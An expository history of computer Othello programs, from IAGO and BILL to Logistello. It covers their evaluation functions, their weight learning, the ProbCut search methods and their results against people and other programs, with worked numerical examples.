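Rosenbloom looked for indirect evidence in the 1980 world championship final, which Cerf won 44–20 and 43–21 against Takuya Mimura of Japan. He gave IAGO every position from both games, with tournament thinking time, and compared its moves with the players' moves.

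| Player and game | Same choice as IAGO, to move 45 | Same choice, moves 46–60 | Discs lost per move, moves 46–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerf, game 1 | 52% | 88% | 0.7 |
| Mimura, game 1 | 55% | 86% | 4.0 |
| Cerf, game 2 | 50% | 88% | 0.5 |
| Mimura, game 2 | 43% | 86% | 1.4 |

IAGO solved the positions from move 46 onwards, so its choices from then on were the best available. Its earlier choices were only estimates, and they agreed with the players' moves half of the time. Over both games, IAGO agreed with the players 59 percent of the time.

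It is hard to say whether 59 percent is high. Rosenbloom compares it with 38 percent for Arthur Samuel's well-known checkers program, but that is a different game, and Samuel counted only identical moves, while Rosenbloom also counted equivalent ones. How often two Othello experts agree would be a better comparison, but nobody had measured that. The percentage also doesn't show who played better. In the first game both players agreed with IAGO 62 percent of the time, and one lost by 24 discs. If IAGO was stronger than the players, which would be consistent with the paper's title, a disagreement might be the players' mistake.

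Rosenbloom also used IAGO's evaluation to measure how much worse the players' moves were than IAGO's choices. Up to move 45, the average gap was about 4,500 points, roughly a tenth of what a 4-to-1 lead in moves is worth at move 30. Cerf's moves were closer to IAGO's than Mimura's were, so IAGO's evaluation resembled the winner's style. But the comparison can't reveal IAGO's own mistakes, because a move that IAGO wrongly undervalued would count as an error by the player.

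IAGO's evaluation was badly wrong for at least two moves, Cerf's moves 39 and 41 in the first game, so Rosenbloom left them out. Both let Mimura reach a corner, but taking it would have badly hurt his position along the next edge, which IAGO's edge table couldn't represent. Rosenbloom was open about the exclusion, and it makes sense for the averages. But the world champion played these moves in a game he won, and IAGO's evaluation didn't capture their purpose.

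Cerf played another sacrifice at move 45, on the X-square g2. Mimura took the h1 corner five moves later, which secured the right-hand edge but let Cerf stabilise discs along the other three sides.

The endgame figures are much stronger evidence. IAGO found that Mimura could have kept his defeat in the first game to two discs at most by playing g7 at move 46, but he played b2. Rosenbloom's averages can be used to calculate how many discs this lost him. An agreement of 86 percent fits six moves out of seven, so Mimura made one mistake in this phase, and an average loss of 4.0 discs over seven moves means that the mistake lost him about 28 discs. Cerf's figures fit one mistake in eight moves, with a loss of about six discs. Adding 28 to Mimura's two-disc defeat and subtracting six gives 24 discs, which was the actual margin.

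Cerf's memory of the game is compatible with this. He told the World Othello Federation he was fairly sure that Mimura had a winning position in the middle game but missed the win. By move 46, according to IAGO's calculation, Mimura could be sure of nothing better than a narrow defeat.

In the second game Mimura may have gone wrong earlier. IAGO rated his position at move 39 as only slightly worse than Cerf's, a difference too small to explain his 22-disc loss. Rosenbloom had the program play both sides from there, with two minutes per move, and Mimura's side won 34–30. This suggests that the game was still open at move 39, provided that IAGO played both sides well.

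So IAGO played the last 15 moves better than either finalist. That is a large advantage when a game is close at move 45, and it may be most of what Cerf noticed when he practised against the programs, but it doesn't help a player who has already lost by then. Inoue had beaten the old version by taking away its legal moves. Whether the new version could have prevented this depends on how it played the first 45 moves, where the analysis is least informative. IAGO's play in that part of the game could certainly have been better, since the later program BILL beat it consistently.

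It is also unclear what "world-championship level" meant in 1980. The World Othello Federation's *World Othello Championship 1980* lists seven players, each from a different country. Mimura beat Cerf 43–21 in the group stage before losing to him in the final, and Cerf beat the English champion, Neil Cogle, by only 33–31. Cerf believed that Mimura knew much more about the game. A program could have been as good as the 1980 world champion and still weaker than many players in Japan, none of whom played the new IAGO.

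One later result counts against Cerf's verdict. The World Othello Federation records that in 1983 he played a match against ODIN, a program by Frey and Atkin, who had shared fourth place at Santa Cruz. He won both games by wipe-out, leaving the program with no discs. Cerf no longer remembered the match when the federation asked him, and two games against one program are a small sample. But only two of the 77 recorded games at Santa Cruz had ended in a wipe-out, so two in a row suggest that Cerf had found a weakness in ODIN. IAGO might have had the same weakness, because its evaluation function did not include the number of discs it had left, and it had been down to two against The Moor.

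## BILL and the programs of the 1980s

Kai-Fu Lee wrote BILL, IAGO's successor, with Sanjoy Mahajan in 1986. Lee was then a computer science graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, where IAGO was also written, and worked mainly on speech recognition. Lee and Mahajan kept IAGO's basic structure and rebuilt the parts they thought were weak.

Leouski (1995), in *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello*, lists four weaknesses of IAGO that Lee and Mahajan set out to fix. IAGO measured only a few features of a position. Rosenbloom had set the weights by hand, which left plenty of room for error. The program added up its features as if they were independent, and it used a single evaluation function for the whole game, although good play in the opening differs from good play later.

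That last criticism is slightly unfair, since two of IAGO's four weights grew as the game went on. But Rosenbloom chose their growth rates by hand too, and the other two weights never changed.

### Looking patterns up

IAGO already stored a value for each of the 6,561 arrangements of an edge. Lee and Mahajan extended this approach so that BILL could recognise hundreds of thousands of patterns in constant time, meaning a lookup takes the same time regardless of how many patterns the table holds.

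This works because a program can turn a pattern into a number. Suppose an empty square counts as 0, a black disc as 1 and a white disc as 2. The program multiplies the value of a1 by 1, b1 by 3, c1 by 9 and so on, tripling the multiplier each time, and adds the results. With black discs on a1 and b1, a white disc on c1 and nothing else on the edge, the total is 1 + 3 + 18 = 22. The program then reads entry 22 of the table, which holds a value computed before the game.

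BILL's edge table included the two X-squares beside the edge, so it covered ten squares and 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements, nine times as many as IAGO's table. IAGO had handled X-squares with a separate correction. BILL's table could give a disc on b2 different values depending on whether the corner was occupied.

The hard part was filling the table with good values. In December 1986, Jan Gray posted a recipe for an edge table on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The recipe set the value of each arrangement of discs on an edge to the average value of the arrangements that could follow it, over every possible move by either side. Lee (1986) replied in *Othello Game in C with Lookahead* that the recipe left out two essential details.

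The first is that some moves are much more likely than others, but a plain average gives them all the same weight. Suppose Black has a1, b1 and c1, White has d1, and the rest of the edge is empty. Black can certainly play e1, because this flips the disc on d1. He can play f1 or g1 only if the move flips a disc further inside the board. He will almost never get to play h1, since White would have to give him the corner.

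The recipe also ignored whose turn it was. Suppose Black has b1, c1 and d1, White has e1, f1 and g1, and both corners are empty. Whoever moves first takes a corner and permanently holds seven of the edge's eight squares. Swapping the colours and reading the edge backwards gives the same arrangement, so Gray's averages must be zero, which misses the advantage of moving first.

IAGO's table had taken both points into account, and Lee credited Rosenbloom with the approach. BILL's 1986 table used a more complicated version, which combined a minimax search with what Engel calls "fabricated probabilities" in *Learning a Reversi Board Evaluator with Minimax*. The table therefore still contained a lot of human opinion.

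Counting moves had taken most of IAGO's evaluation time, and tables can speed this up too. Every legal move flips discs along at least one line, so a table can list the moves that each arrangement of a line makes legal. The program looks up every row, column and diagonal and adds up the counts. This counts a move twice if it flips discs along two lines, but a programmer may well accept a slightly wrong count that takes a fraction of the time.

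According to Engel, faster evaluation and better search gave BILL an advantage of roughly two plies over IAGO. Each extra ply multiplied IAGO's work by about four, so IAGO would have needed a computer about sixteen times as fast to search two plies deeper in the same time.

Myron Souris described some of the search methods of the later version, BILL 3.0, in an entry on Othello for a puzzle archive in 1992. BILL stored positions it had already searched in a hash table, so it did not have to search them again when it reached them by a different order of moves. It also used zero-window search. Once the program has found a good move, this method saves computation by checking only whether each alternative is better, not by how much. On average, BILL 3.0 searched eight plies in the middle game, compared with 6.3 for IAGO.

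### Learning from 3,000 games

In 1988 Lee and Mahajan replaced some of BILL's hand-tuned weights with values calculated from games. They had the old version play 3,000 games against itself and labelled each position a win or a loss for the player to move, according to who won the game.

The method treats won and lost positions as two groups. For each group, it calculates the average of each feature, how widely it varies, and how strongly the features rise and fall together. A new position gets a high score if it looks more like the won positions than the lost ones.

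Lee and Mahajan assumed that the features in each population follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, extended to several features at once. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, gives the mathematics. Let x be the list of n feature values in a position and let C stand for either population, W for won or L for lost. The density of the population at x, which measures how common such positions are in it, is

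p(x | C) = (2π)^(−n/2) · |Σ_C|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ d_C(x)),

with d_C(x) = (x − μ_C) Σ_C⁻¹ (x − μ_C)ᵀ.

Here μ_C is the list of average feature values. Σ_C is the covariance matrix, a square table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The vertical bars stand for the determinant, a single number that measures overall spread. The quantity d_C(x) is a squared distance between the position and the population average, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the features.

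If won and lost positions are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the two densities into a chance of winning:

P(win | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))),

f(x) = ½ [d_L(x) − d_W(x)] + ½ [log |Σ_L| − log |Σ_W|].

When f is 0 the chance is 50 percent, and a higher f always means a higher chance. The program can therefore compare moves by f alone.

The formula contains squares and products of features. If both populations have the same covariance matrix Σ, these cancel, and what remains is an ordinary weighted sum:

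f(x) = (μ_W − μ_L) Σ⁻¹ (x − ½(μ_W + μ_L))ᵀ.

This simpler case shows why a program must not count correlated features twice. Suppose the program measures its lead in legal moves and its lead in potential moves. Each lead averages +2 in won positions and −2 in lost ones, with a standard deviation of 4, so the variance is 16. The program is scoring a position in which it leads by 4 on both.

With the first feature alone, f is the difference between the averages divided by the variance and multiplied by the lead, which gives 4/16 · 4 = 1, or a 73 percent chance of winning. With both features, f is 2/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them.

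| Features used | f | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One feature only | 1.00 | 73% |
| Both, correlation 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 1.33 | 79% |
| Both, correlation 0.8 | 1.11 | 75% |

The two features have a correlation of 0.8, so a player who leads in legal moves usually leads in potential moves too, and the second lead adds very little to f. If the features were unrelated, the second lead would be new evidence and would double f.

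The mistake can change the program's move. Another move might leave it level on both features but with an edge advantage, unrelated to mobility, worth f = 1.5, which gives an 82 percent chance of winning. A program that treats all its features as independent calculates an 88 percent chance for the first move and plays it. The true chance for that move is 75 percent, so the program has chosen the worse one.

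IAGO's potential mobility term was prone to this problem because it added three counts that mostly measured the same thing. Rosenbloom could compensate only by choosing a suitable weight for the total. BILL's method corrected for the overlap automatically, using correlations found in the games.

Lee and Mahajan also accounted for the stage of the game. BILL learned a separate evaluation function for each move from the 25th to the 48th, 24 in all. After move 48 only twelve squares are empty, and the program could solve the rest of the game. Each game passes through each stage once, so 3,000 games provide about 3,000 positions per stage. That is plenty, because each function has so few unknowns. With four features, for instance, each of the two populations has four averages, four variances and six covariances, so one function needs 28 numbers.

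Each function estimates the probability of winning, so 70 percent means the same at move 30 as at move 45. IAGO scored positions in points, whose meaning could change from one move to another.

D. H. Mitchell tried to calculate Othello weights from the results of games before BILL. Buro mentions Mitchell's 1984 master's thesis at Northwestern, Frey's university, which used regression to predict the final disc difference from the features of a position. BILL may have been the first strong program to learn this way, and *The strong learning othello programs* (2013), an annotated list, describes it as the first of its kind.

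Predicting the chance of winning suits a tournament better than predicting the disc margin. Suppose one move leads to a certain 34–30 win, and another wins by 30 discs 60 percent of the time and loses by 10 otherwise. The second move wins by 14 discs on average and the first by only 4, so a program that maximises its average margin will choose the second, while one that maximises its chance of winning will choose the first.

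### How much the learning helped

Engel reports that the learned version of BILL beat the old one by two to one from evenly matched starting positions. It did so even though the old version had played all the training games. At move 30, the old version had only its hand-made formula and a search of a few plies to judge a position. The training labels came from the ends of the games, where BILL could play perfectly, so the learned version could apply some of that later knowledge to earlier positions.

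But the labels were sometimes wrong. If Black had a won position at move 30 and threw the game away at move 40, the method labeled the position at move 30 a loss for Black. Random mistakes like this tend to average out over thousands of games. But if the old BILL misjudged some type of position whichever side it was playing, neither side would have punished the error, and the new version would have learned it too. Leouski similarly writes that the evaluation function could only be as good as the database of games.

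A second problem, Buro points out, is that strong players and programs all try to do well on the features they know about, so these features hardly vary in their games and a statistical method gives them too little weight. A program can't learn how bad it is to give away a corner for nothing if no one does so in the games it trains on, so Buro wanted some blunders in his own training games.

He also disagreed with Lee and Mahajan about the squares and products in the formula. They had justified these terms by pointing out that the features were correlated, but the weighted sum in the example above already accounts for correlation. The extra terms help only if the features vary differently in won positions than in lost ones.

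Buro tested this with two versions of his own program, Logistello, one using the full formula and one using the weighted sum. With 30 minutes per side, the weighted sum won 112 games, lost 73 and drew 15. The full formula slowed the program by about 20 percent, so Buro also tried giving that version 38 minutes and the weighted sum 30, and the two scored almost exactly the same. He also found that the covariance matrices for won and lost positions were nearly the same.

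This suggests that most of BILL's improvement came from calculating the weights instead of guessing them. It does not prove that the extra terms were useless in BILL, because Logistello used different features. It also weakens one of the criticisms of IAGO, since a weighted sum does not have to treat its features as independent if whoever chooses the weights accounts for the correlations.

Leouski writes that BILL completely surpassed IAGO, though he gives no scores. The 1986 version of BILL already searched two plies deeper than IAGO before any learning was added, so the later version that used learning had both better judgment and a deeper search.

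The endgame was the only area where BILL had hardly improved on IAGO. Souris puts BILL's endgame search range at 13 to 15 empty squares under tournament conditions, the same as IAGO's in 1981. Pattern tables were probably little help here because a program that searches to the last disc only has to count the discs. BILL's progress was in the middle game, where IAGO had been weakest.

### Tournaments after Santa Cruz

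Amateurs with cheap computers could still do well in the mid-1980s. Lance Fortnow, later a professor of computer science, wrote a program called Excalibur with a high school friend, Chris Eisnaugle. He recalls in the post *Excalibur* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, that their first attempt played terribly. They contacted Frey, who told them about alpha-beta search and edge tables.

Excalibur maximised its mobility early in the game, tried to control the edges and corners in the middle game, and played the last 14 moves perfectly. In 1986 it came third in a tournament at California State University, Northridge, running on an IBM PC. Five years earlier, IAGO had needed a mainframe to solve the endgame with about the same number of moves left.

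In 1989 Fortnow and Eisnaugle played by telephone in another computer tournament, the American championship for programs, and finished fifth. Lee's program beat them and won the event.

Research on the game was also growing. The bibliography on the Chessprogramming wiki lists three papers from 1989 in one volume on game programs. Clarence Hewlett wrote about special hardware for analysing endgames, and Greg Gupton applied a genetic algorithm, which improves a program by combining and altering its better versions. Anders Kierulf, who had come seventh at Santa Cruz, covered topics including the value of corners, reasons to avoid the edges, and parity, the question of which player gets the last move in an empty region.

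From 1989 programs could also meet at the Computer Olympiad, an international event covering many games. Six programs played Othello at the second one, in 1990. The results in Game AI Forum's *2nd Computer Olympiad, Othello* give two points for a win, so the maximum was ten:

| Place | Program | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dumbo | 8 |
| 2 | Vers2 | 8 |
| 3 | Microb | 7 |
| 4 | Vega | 4 |
| 5 | OT | 3 |
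| 6 | Iago | 0 |

Dumbo took the gold medal by winning a playoff 2–0.

The Iago in last place may or may not have been Rosenbloom's program, which went unbeaten in 1981. The table gives no author, country or computer for any entrant, and a second programmer could easily have named an Othello program after the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*. A score of zero also seems low for even an old version of Rosenbloom's program, in a field that was not uniformly strong. If the program was his, its failure to win a game would show how much programs had improved in nine years, but without the author's name the result is not evidence of that.

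BILL did not play in the 1990 event. According to Souris, the top three programs at the fourth Olympiad, in 1992, were Othel du Nord (France), Aida (Netherlands) and Jacp'Oth (France). BILL was again not among them, so these results can't show whether the European programs had caught up with it.

### Games against people

In all these tournaments, programs played other programs. The evidence of their strength against people is mostly testimony, and the most informative is Lee's Usenet post of December 1986. Gray had claimed that anyone who added an edge table to a program would never beat it again. Lee thought the best programs were "probably better than the best humans", but he told readers not to take Gray's claim seriously.

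He wrote that he knew many extremely good players who could beat all but the best three or four programs in the world. He had beaten several programs that had good edge tables and took mobility into account, although he was well below the level of an average tournament player. He thought an edge table kept a program from losing and mobility made it good.

The two statements are compatible if a handful of programs were far ahead of the rest. Most programs at the time, including some with all the well-known ingredients, were still well inside the human range, and a moderate club player could hope to beat them. Lee is credible on this point because a programmer has no obvious reason to play down what programs can do. His opinion of the best programs deserves more caution, because BILL was presumably one of the three or four and he mentioned no games between them and the best human players.

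Souris was more hesitant in 1992, despite six more years of progress, writing that the best programs may have reached or surpassed the best humans. His evidence was the papers on IAGO and BILL, both written by the programs' own developers, and Cerf's remark after Santa Cruz eleven years earlier.

Souris does report one result against a strong human. BILL 3.0 beat Brian Rose 56–8 when Rose was the highest-rated Othello player in the United States, before he became world champion and wrote his strategy book. Souris doesn't give the date or conditions, but he lists the game under 1990, beside Lee and Mahajan's paper of that year, *The Development of a World Class Othello Program*, so BILL probably played it in 1990 or before. It is unknown whether this was a serious game with tournament clocks or a casual one, or whether the two played any others.

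A 48-disc margin is very large between good players, about twice Cerf's in each game of the 1980 final, but margins in Othello exaggerate differences in skill. A player who runs out of safe moves can lose most of the board in the last few turns, and strong players sometimes lose badly.

The game against Rose is good evidence that BILL could decisively beat one of the best players in America, but the strongest players in the world were mostly in Japan, and BILL has no recorded games against them. Fortnow entered a human tournament in the 1980s and was briefly ranked 35th in the country, which suggests that few Americans were competing.

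## How Logistello worked

Michael Buro started experimenting with Othello evaluation in 1991 at the University of Paderborn in Germany, where his program Logistello became part of his doctoral thesis. Logistello won its first tournament in 1993, and he kept improving it after he moved to the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. Lee and Mahajan had used games to calculate the weights BILL gave to a few features they had designed by hand. Buro used data, mostly from games between programs, to produce far more of Logistello, including the values in its pattern tables, its rule for skipping parts of the search and its opening book.

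### Forty-six table lookups

To evaluate a position, Logistello looked up 46 values and added them together. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, lists the groups of squares that the tables covered. The rows in this list include the matching columns:

| Pattern | Squares | Places on the board | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of four | 4 | 4 | 81 |
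| Diagonal of five | 5 | 4 | 243 |
| Diagonal of six | 6 | 4 | 729 |
| Diagonal of seven | 7 | 4 | 2,187 |
| Diagonal of eight | 8 | 2 | 6,561 |
| Row next to the edge | 8 | 4 | 6,561 |
| Third row from the edge | 8 | 4 | 6,561 |
| Fourth row from the edge | 8 | 4 | 6,561 |
| Edge with its two X-squares | 10 | 4 | 59,049 |
| 2×5 block in a corner | 10 | 8 | 59,049 |
| 3×3 block in a corner | 9 | 4 | 19,683 |

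The patterns overlap. The corner a1, for example, belongs to six of the 46 places: two edges, two 2×5 blocks, one 3×3 block and one long diagonal. The evaluation of a position p is

f(p) = T₁(p) + T₂(p) + … + T₄₆(p) + parity(p),

where each T is the table value for the arrangement at one place. The parity term depends only on whether the number of empties is odd or even, which decides who gets the last move of the game if nobody passes.

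The formula has no term for mobility, which had been central to IAGO, and doesn't need one. BILL had already used tables of lines to count legal moves, and Logistello's line tables can include the value of those moves directly. Similarly, its corner and edge tables can include the value of stable discs.

Logistello had separate tables for 13 stages of the game, each covering four discs, so the same corner arrangement could have one value after 20 moves and another after 40. Mirror images shared a value, which left 113,877 different arrangements per stage, or about 1.48 million weights in total. Buro's *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* gives the total as roughly 1.5 million. His 2000 survey gives 1.2 million, perhaps because it leaves out arrangements too rare to receive a value.

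All this took little computation. Logistello turned each arrangement into a number in base three, as BILL did, with 0 for a white disc, 1 for an empty square and 2 for a black disc. Flipping a white disc to black adds twice that square's place value, so after each move the program only had to adjust the numbers for the patterns the move changed. On a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a fast PC of 1997, it searched about 160,000 positions per second in the middle game. IAGO had evaluated about 250 positions per second, taking about four milliseconds for each. Much of that difference is due to faster computers, but Logistello reached its speed with a far more detailed evaluation.

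### Fitting a million weights

Nobody could choose that many values by hand. Buro instead collected training positions, gave each one a score r for the final result, and looked for the weights w that made the total squared error as small as possible:

E(w) = Σ (r_k − f_w(p_k))²,

where the sum runs over all training positions p_k, and f_w(p_k) is the evaluation with weights w.

Solving directly for a million weights was impractical, so Buro used gradient descent, which improves them in small steps. All weights start at zero. In each round, the method calculates the error of every training position, then changes each weight by a fraction of the average error of the positions in which its arrangement occurs.

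A toy program with only two patterns shows one round of this. Its corner pattern has two arrangements, A and B, and its edge pattern also has two, C and D. The training set has four positions, and the method moves each weight by half of the average error:

| Arrangements | Final score | Prediction after one round | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | +12 | +6.5 | +5.5 |
| A and D | +4 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
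| B and C | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B and D | −10 | −4.5 | −5.5 |

All weights start at zero, so the errors before this round equal the final scores. A occurs in the positions that ended +12 and +4, an average error of +8, so its weight becomes +4. Likewise, B becomes −3, C becomes +2.5 and D becomes −1.5. The total squared error falls from 264 to 65. Another round halves every remaining error, and further rounds bring the predictions closer to the true scores.

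For Logistello, Buro ran 250 rounds over about eleven million positions, which took some 30 hours on a 333 MHz Pentium II. These figures are for a version he describes as very similar to the one that played Murakami in August 1997.

The programmer deliberately used the average error. The textbook method adds up the errors, so the weight of an arrangement that occurs in a million positions changes much faster than the weight of one that occurs in fifty. When the calculation stops, the rare arrangement's weight might still be near zero, even if the arrangement is very important.

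Rare arrangements also have a more basic problem, overfitting. If an arrangement occurs in only two training positions, and both happened to end in big wins for other reasons, the fit would wrongly give it a large value. Buro addressed this by checking how often each arrangement occurred at each stage. He suggested fitting a separate weight if it occurred about 20 times or more, and setting the weight to zero if it occurred about four times or fewer. For counts in between, the program can merge neighbouring stages. An arrangement with 8 examples at one stage, and 7 and 9 at the stages on either side, would get a single weight based on all 24.

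In July 1997, a month before the match with Murakami, Buro also generated extra positions with rare arrangements to fill gaps in the tables. His lecture slides *A Generalized Linear Evaluation Model* (Buro, 2002) still list a better treatment of rare arrangements as future work.

*Keyano Unplugged* describes a different approach by Mark Brockington of the University of Alberta, who wrote the rival program Keyano. He trained neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on the values of common arrangements and used them to estimate the values of rare ones. He then averaged each estimate with whatever data he had for that arrangement. Unlike a plain table, this method uses the fact that similar arrangements tend to have similar values.

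### Where the training positions came from

The early versions of Logistello learned from about 60,000 games, which took two years to collect. Older versions and REV, a program by Buro's colleague Igor Đurđanović, played these games. To get a wide range of positions, the games started from every possible seven-move opening, most of them unbalanced. Each game took 10 to 20 minutes and added about 42 new positions on average, so the collection had roughly 2.5 million positions.

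Some of BILL's labels were wrong because players had lost games from winning positions. Buro reduced this problem by having the programs solve each game 20 moves before the end, and by using newer versions of Logistello to search the collection for obvious mistakes. He also put all the games into one tree. If a player lost from a position in one game but a winning move from it appeared in another, the position counted as won.

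Positions from real games are not typical of those a program has to evaluate, because its search also examines the consequences of terrible moves that nobody would play, so the evaluation function has to identify terrible positions too. Buro therefore came to recommend saving a random sample of the positions that the search reached. The program can score those near the end of the game exactly, fit the weights for that stage, use these weights to score slightly earlier positions, and repeat the process back towards the opening.

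This sampling creates its own bias. Most moves in a search tree are bad, so in a random position from the tree, the opponent has usually just made a mistake and the player to move is doing well. A fit to such positions therefore overvalues having the move. Buro corrected for this by also including, for each sampled position, the position after the best reply, with the opposite score.

### From chances of winning to disc scores

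Until 1997, Logistello used the same kind of patterns but filled the tables by estimating the value of each arrangement separately, from how often players won when it occurred. It then used logistic regression, which gave the program its name, to combine 13 features, including two measures of mobility, into a weighted sum. The program turned this sum into a chance of winning with the same formula as BILL.

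Lee and Mahajan had calculated BILL's weights by assuming that the features follow bell curves. Logistic regression instead finds the weights that make the observed wins and losses most probable. It doesn't assume bell curves, so it can also handle a feature like parity, which has only two values.

Buro tested logistic regression against BILL's method in tournaments of 200 games with 30 minutes per side. It won 116 games, lost 69 and drew 15 against BILL's full formula with squares and products. Against the simpler weighted sum, also based on bell curves, it won 93, lost 72 and drew 35. By Buro's cautious statistical test, only scores above 59 percent were significant, so the 55 percent against the weighted sum may have been luck. The full formula was clearly worse than logistic regression and needed about 50 percent more time to compete with it on equal terms.

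In March 1997 Buro replaced this evaluation function with one whose weights were all fitted together. The old method had counted the same advantage more than once. Suppose two arrangements always occur together, in positions that lead to a final score of +10. Estimated separately, each gets a value of 10, so they add up to 20. A joint fit gives them 5 each, which adds up to the correct 10. The old method could compensate by reducing the weight of a whole pattern, but it couldn't adjust some arrangements in the pattern differently from others.

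To measure the improvement, Buro played tournaments of 140 games between the old and new evaluation functions at fixed search depths. The table gives the old one's score in percent when it searched equally deep, one ply deeper and two plies deeper:

| Depth of the new version | Same depth | One ply deeper | Two plies deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 59 | 83 |
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 70 |
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 61 |
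| 7 | 26 | 44 | 48 |
| 9 | 32 | 38 | 54 |

The old version could match the new one by searching one ply deeper when the new version searched only a few plies, but it needed two extra plies when the new version searched seven to nine. Buro estimates that this two-ply advantage was equivalent to using a computer ten times as fast. Logistello searched even deeper in real games, so the gain there was probably at least as large.

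Buro was surprised by the size of the improvement, since he had used the same patterns and training positions and had even removed the mobility features. He credits fitting the pattern weights jointly. But Brockington writes that the old function estimated the chance of winning, while the new one estimated the final disc score, which contains more information because it distinguishes a two-disc win from a forty-disc win. Buro's tournaments don't show how much each change contributed.

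Adding pattern knowledge helped Logistello only up to a point. After the match with Murakami, Buro added patterns of 16 squares. Each has 43 million possible arrangements, but he stored only the roughly 88,000 that occurred at least 75 times in his eleven million positions. With one of these patterns, the program ran 11 percent slower but still won about 56 percent of the points in 434 games against the version without it. With all three that he had designed, it ran 20 percent slower and won only 54 percent.

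### Skipping branches that probably don't matter

Logistello's basic search would have been familiar to the programmers of BILL. It used iterative deepening, zero-window search, lists of killer moves, and a hash table with room for about two million positions. Logistello's distinguishing feature was ProbCut, which Buro (1995) introduced as a selective form of alpha-beta that would work in any game.

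Alpha-beta search starts on each position with two bounds, called the search window. The lower bound, α, is a score the player to move can already get elsewhere in the tree. The upper bound, β, is a score the opponent can already hold that player to. The opponent will avoid a position worth β or more, and the player will avoid one worth α or less, so the search needs an exact value only when it falls between α and β.

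Alpha-beta skips a branch only when it is certain that the branch can't matter. Buro noticed that the program could often be almost certain for much less work, because a shallow search gives a good prediction of what a deep one will find. He expressed this as

v = a · v' + b + e,

where v is the value from a deep search, v' the value from a shallow search, a and b are constants, and e is an error that follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. He calculated a, b and σ by searching a large number of positions to both depths.

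During a game, the program does the shallow search first. It skips the deep one if

a · v' + b ≥ β + tσ or a · v' + b ≤ α − tσ,

where the threshold t sets how sure it has to be.

Suppose a is 1, b is 0, the standard deviation is 4 discs, the threshold is 1.5 and the upper bound is +2. The shallow value then has to exceed the bound by 1.5 · 4 = 6 discs, so the program prunes if the shallow value is 8 or more. The bell curve gives the risk that a deep search would have returned less than +2 after all:

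| Shallow value | Distance above the bound | Risk of a wrong cut | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 standard deviation | 16% | Search deeper |
| 8 | 1.5 standard deviations | 7% | Prune |
| 10 | 2 standard deviations | 2% | Prune |

The program only has to check whether the shallow value is at least 8, which a zero-window search can do quickly.

Buro's first version made this test at positions with eight plies of search remaining, using a four-ply search. If each ply multiplies the work by four, as it did for IAGO, the shallow search takes 1/256 as much work as the deep one. A failed test therefore adds very little work. When the test succeeds, the program saves nearly the entire deep search and can use that time to look deeper elsewhere.

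With ProbCut, Logistello won 74 percent of the points in 70 games against the version that searched every branch. Buro (2002), in *Multi-ProbCut Search*, chose the threshold by playing tournaments with different values between 0.5 and 2.5 and keeping the best. A threshold of 1.5 did best and 1.0 was almost as good, but values in between did worse. It's hard to see why, and with 70 games per tournament it may well have been chance. If the 74 percent comes from one of these tournaments, it is probably a little too high because Buro picked the best of many results, but the advantage over full search is too large to be explained this way.

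Chess programs of the time often used a different shortcut, the null move. The program lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if its own position is still good enough, it prunes the branch. This relies on a free move being an advantage, which it often isn't in Othello, so Brockington writes that null moves do not work directly in the game. ProbCut instead needs only an evaluation function good enough for shallow and deep searches to agree most of the time.

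### Multi-ProbCut

In 1996 Buro extended the idea to Multi-ProbCut. The program now made the test at many heights in the tree, up to positions with 17 plies of search remaining, where it predicted the result from a search of only five plies. Even if each ply only tripled the work, the five-ply search would take about 1/500,000 as much work as the full one.

He also varied the threshold by stage of the game, using 1.0 in the opening and 1.5 in the middle game. In the example above, an opening position would therefore need a shallow value of only 6. The program ran very shallow tests first and went deeper only if they were inconclusive, so it could discard extreme positions almost immediately.

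Multi-ProbCut won 72 percent of the points in 140 games against ordinary ProbCut, and about 80 percent against full search. In selected lines it searched five to seven plies deeper than full search in the same time. It was as strong as full search with only 4 percent of the time, or 72 seconds per game against 30 minutes.

According to the program's home page, *LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002), in a 1997 game with 30 minutes per side Logistello searched 10 to 15 plies in full and followed selected lines to 18 to 23 plies. IAGO had averaged 6.3 plies and BILL eight.

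Brockington independently developed a method similar to Buro's for his program Keyano, and so did Martin Piotte and Louis Geoffroy for Hannibal. By 1997 the best programs all searched selectively, so Multi-ProbCut gave Logistello no great advantage over its closest rivals.

### The endgame

On the same 200 MHz PC, Logistello searched about 480,000 positions per second in the endgame, three times as many as in the middle game. It could usually determine whether a position was won, drawn or lost with 22 to 26 empty squares left, and the exact score a ply or two later. IAGO and BILL could do this with at most about 15 empty squares.

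There are about 10^21 orders in which to fill 22 empty squares, compared with about 10^12 for 15. In five minutes, Logistello could look at about 144 million positions, so its search from 22 empties had to skip nearly all the possible sequences of moves. Over those 22 moves, it could consider an average of only about 2.3 moves per turn.

Good move ordering made this possible. The strongest programs used their middle-game evaluation to decide which moves to try first in the endgame. They also saved time on the last move of the game by counting the discs it would flip without flipping them. In May 1995, Buro added a search that followed the most promising lines first, which solved close positions faster.

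The program has the most difficulty just before it can solve the rest of the game. If it starts an exact search too early, it may run out of time without an answer and miss a winning move that an ordinary search would have found. Buro's remedy, EndCut, applies the idea of ProbCut to the endgame. The program solves the position while skipping branches whose result it can predict with reasonable confidence, then repeats the search with stricter requirements while time remains.

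EndCut could usually find the result at least four plies earlier than an exact solver, with high confidence but no proof. Logistello switched to it when the number of discs on the board plus its ordinary search depth reached 61. For example, it would switch at 38 discs, with 26 squares empty, if its ordinary search reached 23 plies. Buro's list of improvements and their dates doesn't mention EndCut, so it is unclear whether the 1997 program already had it in this form.

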